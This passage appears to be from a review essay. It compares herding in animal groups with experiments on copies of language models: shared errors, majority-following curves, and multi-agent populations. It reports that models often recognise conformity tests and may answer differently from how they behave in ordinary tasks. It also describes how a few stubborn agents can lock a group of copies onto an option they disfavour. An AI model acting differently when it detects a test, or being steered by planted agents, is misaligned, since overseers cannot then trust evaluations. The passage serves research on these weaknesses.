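Sueur and colleagues compared the simulation results with five real groups living in large enclosures: two of Tonkean macaques and one each of rhesus macaques, brown lemurs and white-faced capuchins. As in the simulation, the central individual attracted more followers relative to the others in groups with more centralised networks. The time the whole group took to leave also followed the predicted pattern. The wait for the first follower did not, although unequal attention affected that measure most clearly in the simulation.

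The model also underestimated the central individual's advantage in number of followers, which was about a hundred times as large in the real groups. There were only five groups, and the model's average strength of copying came from those same groups, so the comparison supports little more than the direction of the effect.

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2015), in *Collective Movement in the Tibetan Macaques (Macaca thibetana)*, watched a wild group with 12 adults leave a feeding site in eastern China. They counted how many adults set off in the first five minutes, including the first to leave. The group as a whole never moved when fewer than three adults set off, and always moved when seven or more did, which is a majority of the adults. When three to six set off, the group moved on 40% to 85% of occasions, with no consistent trend as the number grew. Wang and colleagues conclude that seven or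 more adults act as a quorum, and that below seven it matters which animals leave early.

Both conclusions are plausible, but the data allow other explanations. Staff fed these monkeys corn, and the group regularly went back to the forest afterwards. If most of them had finished eating, many would leave early and many more soon after, even if they ignored one another. Researchers can't stop wild monkeys from seeing each other, so there is no baseline showing how they would leave without copying.

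The evidence that identity matters is also indirect. High-ranking adults and adults that had close companions at other times of day more often left early with others. This doesn't show that the rest of the group was more likely to follow when a high-ranking monkey was among the first to leave. The result for males is a rank correlation of 0.80 across four animals, and one in six random orderings of four animals would give a correlation at least that high.

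Sperber and colleagues provide better evidence that lemurs respond to particular companions. They recorded 167 group departures by 31 red-fronted lemurs in four groups in Madagascar. Pairs that groomed and huddled together more tended to leave closer together in time. Lemurs also followed sooner when they were close to the animal that had just left. Because lemurs with strong bonds tend to sit near each other, the researchers could not fully separate the effect of bonds from the effect of distance.

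Yet the lemurs' selective copying did not split the group. The whole group followed in about 65% of successful starts, and only two starts attracted no followers. Social ties affected the order and timing of departure, though age and sex had more influence on the overall pattern. Females usually went first, juveniles travelled in the middle and males often came last.

All of these studies are limited because they observed departures rather than choices between two options. An animal that doesn't join a departure remains with the others who stayed, so a failed start leaves the group together, just as a successful one does. The observers also had no independent way to tell whether leaving was the right decision. Wang and colleagues mention hamadryas baboons, whose troops go in the direction that most members take, which is closer to a vote. Cockroaches provide better evidence, because researchers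 have measured how groups with differing members choose between two places.

### A minority that leads without being recognised

In *Consensus driven by a minority in heterogenous groups of the cockroach* (2021), Calvo Martín, Eeckhout and colleagues gave groups of ten young American cockroaches a choice between two shelters, one scented with peanut butter. Untrained cockroaches like the smell. The experimenters trained others to lose this preference by giving them electric shocks whenever they entered a scented shelter. The mixed groups had four untrained and six trained members.

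| Group | Trials | Trials ending with at least 90% in one shelter | Share of those in the scented shelter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten untrained | 15 | 100% | 80% |
| Ten trained | 19 | 100% | 37% |
| Four untrained, six trained | 35 | 94% | 64% |

Calvo Martín and colleagues conclude that the untrained minority had more than its share of influence. The final counts support this only weakly. If influence depended only on numbers, the mixed groups might choose the scented shelter 54% of the time, the average of the other two rates weighted by membership. They chose it 21 times out of 33 (64%), and chance would produce at least that many about 18% of the time. Behavior earlier in the trials is better evidence. The untrained cockroaches went under shelter faster, and the scented shelter held significantly more animals from 50 minutes to three hours.

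This influence did not depend on the cockroaches recognising individuals. In the model that fits the results, trained and untrained cockroaches attract others equally strongly. A cockroach stays in a shelter for about 8 minutes on average when alone, 27 minutes with one companion and nearly 5 hours with three. The untrained ones find a shelter almost three times as fast, so they are often the others' first companions. They lead because they arrive early and have a preference. The researchers acknowledge that the shocks may have slowed the trained ones for reasons unrelated to preference, but the effect on who leads would be the same.

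Calvo Martín and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which cockroaches also followed small robots. The robots behaved like cockroaches but preferred the lighter of two shelters, while real cockroaches prefer the darker one. Mixed groups settled together and chose the lighter shelter more often than groups of cockroaches alone did. A few members with a firm preference can thus redirect a group that copies anonymously. The same would presumably hold for copies of an AI agent if a few answered sooner than the rest.

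Contrary to Deneubourg's formula, the cockroach model predicts that consensus is most common in groups of 10 to 15 and becomes rarer in larger ones. In a large group, both shelters soon contain enough cockroaches to make everyone stay, so the group remains divided. Calvo Martín and colleagues tested only groups of ten, so the prediction remains untested. It arises because a shelter's attraction depends on how many cockroaches are in it, regardless of how many are in the other, whereas Deneubourg's ants compare the two branches.

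### What weakened convergence

In the primate and cockroach studies, differences between individuals changed who led and how fast the others followed. They also changed which shelter the cockroaches chose, but in 33 of 35 trials the mixed groups still ended up almost entirely in one place. This is consistent with the theory that unequal attention does not change the threshold for herding, although none of the studies varied attention alone.

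Animals that rely less on others in general do seem to weaken convergence. Some forest tent caterpillars explore away from trails, while others hardly move unless there is a trail to follow. *Individual differences influence collective behaviour in social caterpillars* describes groups that had to choose between two equal foods. According to Despland, when both foods were nutritionally suitable, groups stayed together on one of them, whichever kind of caterpillar predominated. When both were poor, groups made up mostly of inactive caterpillars still stayed together, while groups with more active ones divided between the two.

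The active caterpillars correspond roughly to agents that sometimes ignore the votes. Theory predicts that herding will end if there are enough of these agents. The experiment doesn't show how many it takes, because nobody measured how closely each caterpillar followed the trail. Dividing had no benefit here, since the two foods were equally poor, and caterpillars in divided groups grew less than those in groups that stayed together.

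## Tests of single AI agents: how alike copies answer and how strongly they follow a majority

An experimenter can ask an AI agent the same question thousands of times, using a new copy with no memory of the earlier attempts each time, which is impossible with an ant. Experimenters can therefore test one agent at a time to measure what copies answer when they see nobody else's choice and how that answer changes when the prompt shows them a majority.

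### What copies answer when they can't see each other

For *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) collected 2.5 million answers from 15 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The models answered 529 Fermi problems, which ask for quantities that people can only estimate roughly, and no copy saw another's answer. They measured each error in powers of ten and split it into a part that all copies of a model share on a question and a part that varies from copy to copy. In the median model, the shared part made up 91% of the variance. By the formula given earlier, 30 copies of such a model are worth about 1.1 independent voices.

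Averaging the answers of a team of 30 copies gave an error only 1.7% smaller than a single copy's in the median model, and 5.4% smaller at most. The reduction would have been between 74% and 79% if the copies' answers had scattered around the right value on every question. Averaging removes the scatter among the answers but not the error they share. For example, if the true value is a thousand and the copies give answers between 800,000 and 1.2 million, their average is still about a thousand times too high.

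When small teams read each other's estimates and revised them over three rounds, the spread within a team fell by 93%, but the shared error hardly changed. Copies that revised without seeing the other copies' answers improved at least as much.

Copies also agree on wrong answers when they choose from a short list. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed coursework in which 53 graduate students asked models from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family each question 50 times. On difficult four-option questions, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers agreed in 77% of cases. The majority was wrong in 48% of those cases, which is more than a third of all cases. A smaller model in the same family gave the same answer less consistently but was about as accurate. Ding also shuffled the options and found that part of the agreement came from a preference for certain positions in the list.

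GPT-4.1 is now an old model, but a smaller check on three Claude models, the newest of them Opus 4.7, found the same overconfidence in the most capable of the three.

In *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) used simulation to test whether a favourite wrong answer is enough to explain such agreement. They took questions that a model had answered in several separate batches, estimated from the other batches how often it gave each answer, and drew simulated answers independently at those rates. They then compared agreement in the wrong batches with agreement in the simulated ones. For five open-weight models on two sets of questions, the simulation reproduced essentially all of the agreement.

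For GPT-4.1, the simulation reproduced 81% to 93% of the agreement on the four-option questions and 59% to 78% on competition mathematics. Zhang and colleagues used Ding's data here. Each student in that data wrote their own prompt, so the answer rates could differ from batch to batch. Allowing for such differences more than accounts for the agreement that the simulation did not reproduce.

The Fermi problems lead to the same conclusion. After Fortuna and Bertalanič subtracted the average error for each question and batch, the correlation between two copies' remaining errors was between −0.01 and 0.03. Copies that don't interact behave like repeated draws from one distribution that differs by question. This is the assumption behind the earlier example of easy and misleading questions.

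Experimenters therefore need a separate no-copying baseline for each question. If blind copies pick A 70% of the time on one question, a hundred of them will give A between about 61 and 79 votes in 95% of runs. A connected group that gives A 95 votes on the same question has almost certainly done some copying. Comparing the group with the model's average accuracy over many questions would not show this.

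### Attempts to make copies differ

Raising the temperature to make copies less alike mostly adds chance error, which averaging already removes. When 91% of the variance is shared, averaging 30 answers leaves 91% of the original variance from the shared error and about 0.3% from chance, so doubling the chance part would hardly affect the total. Fortuna and Bertalanič tried temperatures of 0.4, 0.8 and 1.0 on four models and found that team error changed by about 1% at most. Ding's students used a temperature of 1.0 throughout, and GPT-4.1's copies still agreed with the majority answer 89% of the time on the four-option questions.

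Engineers can no longer control the temperature of many recent models. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) covers 205 models, 33 of which lack this control. They include OpenAI's GPT-5 family and Anthropic's models from Opus 4.7 onward, which either reject the setting or ignore it.

Giving copies different instructions has not helped much either. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), an account of an entry in a mathematics competition, reports that assigning each voter a different strategy, such as trying small cases first or working backwards, did not bring the expected benefit. Changes to the prompts raised or lowered the score by about 2 points, while replacing the model with a stronger one raised it by 8. In the Fermi experiments, giving each copy its own prompt reduced the error slightly, but the reduction was not statistically significant after correcting for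 the number of comparisons.

Mixing different models reduces the overlap, but much of it remains. On the Fermi problems, the errors of two different models had a correlation of 0.59, which makes 30 answers equivalent to about 1.7 independent ones. Mixing five models of similar accuracy reduced the error by 6.6% compared with teams of copies, but no mixture beat the most accurate model on its own. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, a vote among 15 models was right on 84% of questions and the best single model on 91%, even though at least one of the 15 was right on 98%.

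Using more accurate models may not prevent shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% expected by chance. The overlap was greater between more accurate models, even after allowing for whether they came from the same company.

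The same problem affects models that check other models. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine AI judges gave as much information as 2.2 independent judges would. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why a lower correlation can make so little difference. If two models wrongly accept a false claim with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, then the probability that both accept it is

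p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Using a simple classifier that reads each model's internal activity, Gorbett and colleagues measured an average error correlation of 0.36 for pairs of models from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. If two models each accept 20% of false claims, they would both accept 4% of them if their errors were independent, 8.2% with a correlation of 0.26 and 9.8% with a correlation of 0.36. The measured rates of false agreement were 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them. With another type of classifier, pairs from different families did slightly worse than pairs from the same family. A more accurate checker would usually help more than an unrelated one.

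### The measured copying curve

De Marzo and colleagues measured the copying curves of ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in a 2024 study, which *Science Advances* published in revised form in 2026. They used the list of votes and the meaningless options described earlier. The prompt called the other voters "friends" and asked only for the agent's choice, and the agents had no memory of earlier turns.

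In lists for groups of 50, the tanh curve fitted nine of the ten models well. The exception was GPT-3.5 Turbo, because it leaned slightly against narrow majorities. The curves were steep for the GPT-4 models, Llama 3 70B and the two larger Claude 3 models, but shallow for Claude 3 Haiku.

For most of the models, the majority force β fell as the group grew. De Marzo and colleagues could therefore estimate a critical group size, at which β drops to the threshold for unanimity. This threshold is half the natural logarithm of the number of agents. Groups smaller than the critical size soon become unanimous, but in larger groups the time to reach unanimity grows exponentially with the number of agents.

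| Model | Estimated critical size | β at that size | Settled split at that size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | about 30 | 1.7 | about 29 to 1 |
| GPT-4o | about 80 | 2.2 | about 79 to 1 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | about 1,000 | 3.5 | about 999 to 1 |

The last two columns follow from the definition and the magnet model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet has no row because its β was still well above the threshold in groups of 1,000, the largest the researchers tried. The University of Konstanz's press release about the published version, *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus*, gives the same range, from about 30 agents for the simpler models to about 1,000 for the best.

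Herding continues above these sizes. A group at its critical size still has only about one dissenter. A somewhat larger group of GPT-4o agents would have a few more, but nearly all of its agents would still be on one side. Herding stops only when β falls below 1, which happens at a larger size, if at all.

All ten models date from 2023 or 2024 and are now several generations old. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* put the same prompt to six models in 2026. Two of them, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and the Chinese model GLM-5.2, followed the majority so reliably that the slope reached the top of the measurable range. They behaved like the voters in Hisakado and Mori's model who join any majority, however narrow. DeepSeek's chat model had a β of about 1.9 at every group size. For GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, β fell as the group grew.

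### Why copying weakened in larger groups, and whether it still does

*Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* defines critical size differently, as the group size at which β falls to 1, and wrongly attributes this definition to De Marzo and colleagues. It puts that size at roughly 900 agents for GPT-4o and 1,600 for GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3.3 70B, but reports that its method overestimates β in small groups. These numbers can't confirm or refute the critical sizes in the table because the definitions differ.

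The measurements fit the paper's explanation that agents misread only narrow majorities in long lists. A 75–25 split moved the agents fully to the majority option at every group size.

If this is right, a single β can't describe the curve in a large group. At β = 1, the tanh formula gives an agent a 73% chance of following a 75–25 majority, but the observed rate was close to 100%. A large group of such agents could remain near an even split if it started there, yet become almost unanimous if it started with three quarters of its members on one side. So even for the models whose β declines, a large group size would prevent herding after a small chance lead but not after a large early one.

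*Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* added the totals for each option to GPT-4o's prompt, and the decline disappeared. DeepSeek's curve, which had not declined before, stayed the same. The misreading account predicts both results, although the added sentence also made the totals more prominent.

But GPT-4o could identify the more common opinion in long lists when the prompt asked only for that. De Marzo and colleagues had doubted the misreading explanation in 2024 because of similar counting tests. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku, which failed to follow the majority even in groups of 20, named the more common letter about 95% of the time in lists of 201. In lists of 501 that were close to evenly split, they were right 80% and 76% of the time.

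It seems that these models can find a narrow majority in a long list when asked to, but don't reliably do so when asked to pick an opinion. Supplying the totals makes counting unnecessary, so a decline measured with a list of names gives no reason to expect one with a running tally.

The decline may also be a feature of older models. When De Marzo and colleagues (2026) tested the newer models Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3 32B and GPT-5 mini, β held steady or rose slightly between 20 and 500 agents. They suggest that a longer list may make the pressure to conform more noticeable.

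The later study by De Marzo and colleagues also differs from their first in using meaningful opinions, such as renewable energy or fossil fuels, and in describing the others as AI agents instead of friends. But *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* kept the first study's prompt and meaningless letters, and it also found the decline only in models from 2023 and 2024. These results make it unwise to rely on large groups to weaken copying among current models.

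### How the curve compares with Deneubourg's formula

None of these three studies fitted Deneubourg's k and n, but their results still limit the possible values. The formula's slope, nN/(N + 2k), rises with group size N for any positive k, so the formula cannot fit a falling slope like that of the older models, whatever the values of k and n.

A slope that stays level as the number of agents grows fits the Deneubourg model only if k is small. With the ants' values of k = 20 and n = 2, the slope would nearly triple between 20 and 500 agents, from 0.67 to 1.85. For the slope to rise by no more than about a tenth over that range, k can't be much above 1. With k near zero, DeepSeek's level β of 1.9 would correspond to an n of 1.9, close to the ants' value of 2.

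With n = 1.9 and k = 1, the tipping size is just over two agents. If the curve holds for such small groups, herding could begin after far fewer choices than the ants' 40 crossings. This is closer to the behavior of forest tent caterpillars, whose colonies committed to whatever the first explorer found. However, none of these studies measured the response to just two or three earlier votes, where a small k would have most of its effect.

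The tanh curve and Deneubourg's formula also differ when the majority is large. The table compares them at the same slope of 1.9, with k = 0.

| Share of others choosing A | Chance of choosing A, tanh curve | Chance of choosing A, Deneubourg's formula |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 68% | 68% |
| 75% | 87% | 89% |
| 90% | 95% | 98% |
| 95% | 97% | 99.6% |
| 100% | 98% | 100% |

An experimenter would need thousands of answers to tell the tanh curve from Deneubourg's formula at a 75–25 split. At 95–5, a few hundred would be enough, since about 3 in 100 agents dissent under the tanh curve and 4 in 1,000 under Deneubourg's formula. The difference matters for correcting mistakes, because a large unanimous group keeps producing a few dissenters under the tanh curve but none under Deneubourg's formula with k = 0.

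### What else changes the curve

More capable models tend to copy more. De Marzo and colleagues compared a larger and a smaller model in each of three families. The larger model had the higher β for most pairs of opinions, but the difference was pronounced in only one family. This matches the 2024 finding that the models with the best scores on a general knowledge test could keep the largest groups unanimous.

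Prompt wording also matters. In the 2024 tests, five versions of the prompt made little difference to GPT-4 Turbo, but tanh no longer fitted Llama 3 70B's curve for two of them. In the 2026 study, rewording the prompt changed β and h, but tanh still fitted the curves of all three models for all five versions.

In both of their studies, De Marzo and colleagues asked the models for only an answer, and in the 2026 study they turned reasoning off or kept it to a minimum in most of the models that offered it. Agents doing real tasks usually write out some reasoning first. Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2, which *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* describes as reasoning models, had the steepest curves, but they differ from the other models in many ways besides reasoning.

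The same paper has a better-controlled comparison in a different setting, where DeepSeek decided whether simulated households should work, given information that included the inflation rate. When the prompt asked for reasoning first, the correlation between simulated unemployment and inflation strengthened from −0.43 to −0.73. Reasoning can evidently make agents respond more strongly to a signal they all share. It is uncertain whether this is also true of votes, because reasoning could also let an agent notice that the votes contain no evidence.

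Letters and political opinions have no right answer, so these curves don't directly show how an agent behaves when it knows one. The fitted formula multiplies the odds that an agent picks A by e^(2βm), so with β = 2, unanimous opposition divides the odds by about 55. If the formula also holds for factual questions, an agent that gives the right answer 99% of the time at an even split would still give it 64% of the time when everyone else was wrong, but an agent that starts at 90% would give it only 14% of the time. A modest loss of confidence would then make an agent much less able to resist a mistaken majority.

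### Whether models recognise the test

Since the 1950s, psychologists have tested whether people go along with a group that unanimously gives a wrong answer. Language models' training data presumably includes descriptions of these experiments. A model that recognises such a test might give the answer it associates with it, which may differ from what the model would do in an ordinary task.

*The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) makes this objection based on 576 simulated social experiments from 350 papers. When shown the instructions, six recent models correctly identified an experiment's purpose 65% of the time overall and about 84% of the time for studies of conformity and peer influence. In an earlier pilot with older models and 39 papers, the overall figure was 51%, so the problem may be getting worse.

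The researchers also repeated a herding experiment in which an agent answers a multiple-choice question after reading how many others chose each option. In their version, the agent joined a round-table discussion and had to infer the others' views from what they wrote. Agents changed their answers less often, and in some configurations the herd effect vanished. Overall, the odds of a change were about 1.5 times as high when agents read only the counts. For example, if half the agents changed their answers after reading the counts, about 39% would do so after a discussion.

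The discussion hid the purpose of the test, but it also replaced exact numbers with text and let the others give reasons, which an agent can find unconvincing. Any of these changes could have caused the drop in herding. Another of the paper's experiments separates the possible causes better. In that experiment, the share of simulated friendships that followed a well-known theory of social balance fell from 61% to 34% in the redesigned version. About half of the fall seems to come from giving the agents varied backgrounds, and most of the rest from hiding the theory being tested. Recognizing the theory can thus change results substantially, at least when the model has learned what the theory predicts.

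*The PIMMUR Principles* mainly examines whether we can learn about people from simulations. For predicting how AI agents behave, an artificial-looking prompt matters less if the real system looks the same. Software that shows each copy a tally and asks for a vote closely resembles the test, so a model that treats the test as a conformity experiment may treat the software as one too. The measured curves are a weaker guide to agents that exchange arguments or come across each other's choices while doing something else.

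To test whether agents follow the majority because they recognize the experiment, an experimenter could put the same counts in two prompts. One would simply ask for an opinion, and the other would set a long work task in which the counts appear as one field of a shared record. The experimenter could check whether the disguise worked by asking separate copies what each prompt was for. If far fewer copies guessed the purpose of the disguised prompt but the slope stayed the same, recognition could not be the main reason that agents follow the majority.

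## Experiments with whole populations of copies

A copying curve describes one choice by one agent. A small error in the curve could grow over hundreds of choices, and agents that have something to read may give votes less weight than agents that see only votes. Researchers have therefore begun to run experiments on whole populations. One experiment, in which agents recommend songs, uses a running tally, so it tests the version of the Deneubourg model in which choices accumulate.

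### Forty-eight songs and a tally

Hashemi and colleagues took their design from Music Lab, an experiment in which Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts (2006) let people download unfamiliar songs in separate online markets. Hashemi and colleagues used 48 new songs from a music generator, so that models were unlikely to know them from training. Agents got only titles and lyrics. Each agent looked through all 48 titles, picked four, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. Each recommendation added one to that song's count before the next agent's turn.

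For each of 13 models, the team ran 17 separate populations. One of these had 1,440 agents that saw no counts. Another eight each had 720 agents that saw the counts beside titles listed in random order. The other eight also had 720 agents each, but the software sorted the titles by count. In all, 168,480 agents took part.

Showing the counts moved every model's recommendations away from those of agents that saw no counts, and usually concentrated them on fewer songs. On average, the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, rose from 0.45 without counts to 0.71 with counts and titles in random order, and to 0.79 with counts and sorted titles. Splitting the recommendations evenly among 27, 14 and 10 of the 48 songs would give about the same three values.

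The favourites also differed between populations. On average, 57% of the recommendations in one sorted population would have to move to other songs to match another sorted population of the same model, compared with 7% for two random halves of a blind population. When agents could read 12 songs instead of four, the figures were 48% and 4%. Lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.7 did not weaken the effect in the eight models without a reasoning mode.

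Hashemi and colleagues then compared two predictors of a song's share of later recommendations: its share among the first 30 agents in the same population and its share among the blind agents. The table gives the correlations. Those for blind choices cover all of each population's results, including those from the first 30 agents.

| Population | Blind choices, random order | First 30, random order | Blind choices, sorted | First 30, sorted |
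|---|---|---|---|---|
| People in Music Lab | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| Five reasoning models, average | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Eight other models, average | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| GPT-5 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.12 | 0.998 |

A high correlation for the first 30 agents isn't enough to show copying, because 30 blind agents would also predict the choices of later blind agents fairly well, with a correlation of roughly 0.8 for a typical model. Without copying, 1,440 blind agents should predict later choices much better than the first 30 agents do. But the first 30 predicted them better for 12 of the 13 models when titles were in random order, and for all 13 when titles were sorted.

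### What the songs imply about k and n

Nobody has fitted Deneubourg's k and n to these populations, but the results rule out the values for ants (k = 20, n = 2). With those values and 48 options, an early lead should tend to shrink until there are 960 recommendations, which takes at least 240 agents. The first 30 agents can make at most 120 recommendations, yet their choices had a lasting effect. As in the tests of single agents, k must be much smaller than it is for ants.

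The exponent n is harder to estimate. Suppose all 48 songs were equally appealing and agents copied in proportion to the counts, with n = 1. If k were 20, two populations would differ in about 15% of their recommendations. If k were 1, they would differ in about half, which is close to the 57% observed. The variation between populations therefore shows that agents copy, but not that they copy disproportionately.

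Whether a population corrects itself is better evidence about n. Suppose agents are twice as likely to choose song X as song Y when the two have equal counts. Under proportional copying (n = 1), X eventually overtakes Y, however large Y's lead. With n = 2, once the counts are large, Y tends to stay ahead if it has more than twice as many recommendations as X. Hashemi and colleagues split each population's history in half and checked whether later recommendations were closer to the blind ranking. They were closer in some populations and further away in others. When the titles were sorted, the average change was near zero.

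That would be expected if n were above 1. It could also happen under proportional copying if the correction were too slow to notice within 720 agents, and Hashemi and colleagues accept that longer runs might correct themselves. Sorting gives the leader a further advantage that Deneubourg's formula doesn't include.

The experiment differs from the ants' bridge in two other ways. An agent can read only four of the 48 songs, so popularity affects both which songs it reads and which of those it recommends, whereas an agent with two options could consider both. The agents' personas also gave copies of one model somewhat different tastes. Without personas, copying would have less disagreement to overcome, but the blind choices would probably also be more alike.

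### People and more capable models

People in Music Lab corrected their early choices more reliably than the AI populations did. In 15 of 16 populations, later downloads were closer to the independent ranking than earlier ones. The average correlation with that ranking rose from 0.63 to 0.77 when the songs were in random order and from 0.58 to 0.66 when they were sorted. AI populations also moved further from their own blind choices than people did, on average about nine times as far with random order and four times as far with sorting. These ratios compare statistical distances, so they don't mean that nine times as many agents changed their choices.

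The comparison with humans is loose. People listened to recordings, could hear as many songs as they liked and downloaded songs instead of recommending them. In the random-order condition, they also saw a grid instead of a list. Their independent preferences were much more even, with a Gini coefficient of 0.19, so the choices of any 30 people would predict later choices less well even without copying. Hashemi and colleagues call for a matched experiment with people.

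People favoured titles near the top of a list even when it was in random order, while most of the models hardly did. Some of what looks like copying by people in the sorted condition may therefore be a preference for the top of the list, so the gap in copying between people and the models may be larger than it appears.

Models with higher scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of several benchmarks, stayed closer to their blind choices. The rank correlation was −0.85 with sorted titles and −0.55 with random order. This seems to conflict with the tests of single agents, in which more capable models followed votes more closely. The difference in tasks may explain this, if more capable models make better use of whatever information they have. The single agents saw two meaningless letters and a list of votes, so they had only the votes to go on, whereas these agents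 had lyrics to read and a persona's tastes to satisfy.

The effect of capability is hard to separate from the effect of reasoning, because the five reasoning models had an average capability score of 32, while the other eight averaged 11. But reasoning doesn't reliably prevent herding. GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek-R1 are both reasoning models with a score of 19, but with sorted titles, the correlation between the populations' choices and the model's blind choices was 0.63 for R1 and only 0.39 for GPT-5 nano. Popularity also came up in R1's written reasoning in every log. Even for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the highest-scoring of the 13 models, the first 30 agents' choices predicted later choices better than the blind population's choices did.

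### Groups that stay stuck

De Marzo and colleagues (2026) predicted the behavior of groups from that of single agents in the simpler case of two options and votes that can change. They measured the majority force β and the shared bias h for nine models on 100 pairs of opinions, most of them political. They used these values to work out which groups could stay on an option against their own bias, then tested the predictions on groups of 50 copies.

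In one example, copies of Gemma 3 27B chose between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification". Groups that started evenly divided consistently settled on self-identification. When 70% of copies started on biological sex classification, some groups settled on each option, and when 90% did, nearly all groups stayed with it. The same model chose renewable energy over fossil fuels whatever the starting split. Groups of Llama 3.1 8B always returned to gender self-identification, so whether a group can get stuck on an option depends on both the model and the question.

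In a wider test, the researchers ran ten groups on each of 20 opinion pairs per model, with 95% of agents starting on the option the model disfavoured. The boundary calculated from β and h correctly separated the pairs on which groups stayed stuck on that option from those on which they recovered.

This is a real prediction from measurements on single agents, though a fairly easy one. The agents had no memory and saw the votes in shuffled order under random names, so only the current split and chance could affect the next vote. The copying curve therefore fully determines how the group behaves, and a successful prediction mainly confirms that the curve was accurate. For a simple class of agents that all see the same total, *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* proves that a model of one average agent predicts the next total with an error that shrinks as 1/√N, where N is the number of agents.

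More than 60% of the opinion pairs fell inside the boundary for Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and about 30% for GPT-5 mini. On these pairs, a large majority for the disfavoured option would last if something created it. The percentages don't measure how likely such a majority is to arise, and from an even start most groups would move to the option they prefer.

De Marzo and colleagues call a stuck group in this experiment misaligned because it goes against the copies' own bias. The group isn't necessarily wrong, since most of the opinions have no right answer. The researchers estimated that bias from agents looking at lists of votes, so the study has no baseline of copies answering alone.

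### Temporary stubborn agents

De Marzo and colleagues added stubborn agents, which never change their vote, to create a majority for the disfavoured option, and later removed them. Adding 35 stubborn agents to a group of 50 copies moved the group to "biological sex classification", and it stayed there after they were removed. When the options were renewable and non-renewable energy, even 225 stubborn agents had no lasting effect.

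The number of stubborn agents needed depends on β, h and the direction of the push. For the earlier example of β = 2 and h = 0.2, their formula, which ignores chance, gives about 20 to push 50 copies off their preferred option. If the copies are stuck on the other option, it gives just over two to bring them back.

De Marzo and colleagues report that stubborn agents making up less than 10% of the group are sometimes enough. For a group with no bias, the formula gives 10% at β = 1.5 and 19% at β = 2, so such small minorities work mainly on groups that copy only moderately. Stubborn agents could have a larger effect by posting more often than others, because the copies respond to the votes they see, regardless of how many agents cast them.

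The observed tipping points agreed with the formula on average across the models. The researchers gradually changed the number of stubborn agents and allowed 50 update steps at each level before measuring. If a step is one agent's revision, as in their other simulations, many agents would have revised once or not at all before each measurement. The group may then have stayed where it was partly because agents had not had time to respond. The experiment that removed the stubborn agents is better evidence of persistence, because the group stayed where it was with only its own votes to keep it there.

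### Copies that agree on a word

Agents can also converge without seeing how the whole group is divided. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) studied a naming game in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*. Agents meet two at a time, and each picks one of two words. Each gains 100 points if the words match and loses 50 if they don't. Each agent remembers its last five meetings.

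For each of the 1,365 possible memories, the researchers extracted the probability that a model would choose each word, then simulated groups from those probabilities. Running the models directly gave very similar results. This method also predicts group behavior from measurements of single agents, and it covers agents with some memory.

A lone GPT-4o agent with an empty memory had no preference between the words "White" and "African". Groups of these agents usually agreed on "African", and larger groups did so more often.

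| Number of agents | Groups that agreed on "African" | Slight push against chance |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60% | 62% |
| 10 | 72% | 72% |
| 100 | 98% | 97% |
| 1,000 | 100% | over 99.9% |

The last column comes from a simple calculation in which a constant push towards one word competes with chance fluctuations that shrink as 1/√N. The calculation takes the strength of the push from the result for 10 agents, so only the other rows test it. The earlier example of copies with a 52% preference uses the same rule.

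But here the agents had no initial preference. In a 2025 preprint with the same title, Flint, Aiello and colleagues count a model as neutral only if its two probabilities are almost exactly equal before any meeting. The push must therefore come from how agents respond to what they remember. They might, for example, switch more readily after hearing "African" than after hearing "White". Something similar may have happened in the scented-shelter experiment, where the cockroaches' attraction to one another seemed to depend on which shelter they were in.

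A no-copying baseline can't detect this kind of bias and can even predict the wrong word. Single Llama 3.1 agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to agree on "gay". Repeated runs can also mislead, because above a certain size every group that agreed chose the same word, as it would if the copies shared a preference and ignored each other. That size ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. Starting some groups on the other word would help to distinguish copies influencing each other from a shared preference alone, because the paper's theory shows that agreement on either word is often stable once reached.

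The points give agents a reason to match that voters on a tally don't have. *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (Tanaka, 2026) removed the points and found a similar pattern. GPT-4o agents named the same thing either "Dog" or "Cat", and a randomly chosen listener saw one speaker's choice at a time. In groups of eight, the winning name varied between runs, while groups of 800 consistently chose "Cat".

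In Tanaka's model, a listener shifts its belief partway towards the label it sees, which on average does not amplify a majority. Chance alone brings the group to agreement, as it does for Kirman's ants, and the number of rounds needed grows in proportion to the group's size. A weak bias therefore has longer to act in a large group, while chance has less effect in each round. So copies can reach full agreement without the disproportionate copying that Deneubourg's model requires.

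### Discussions with a right answer

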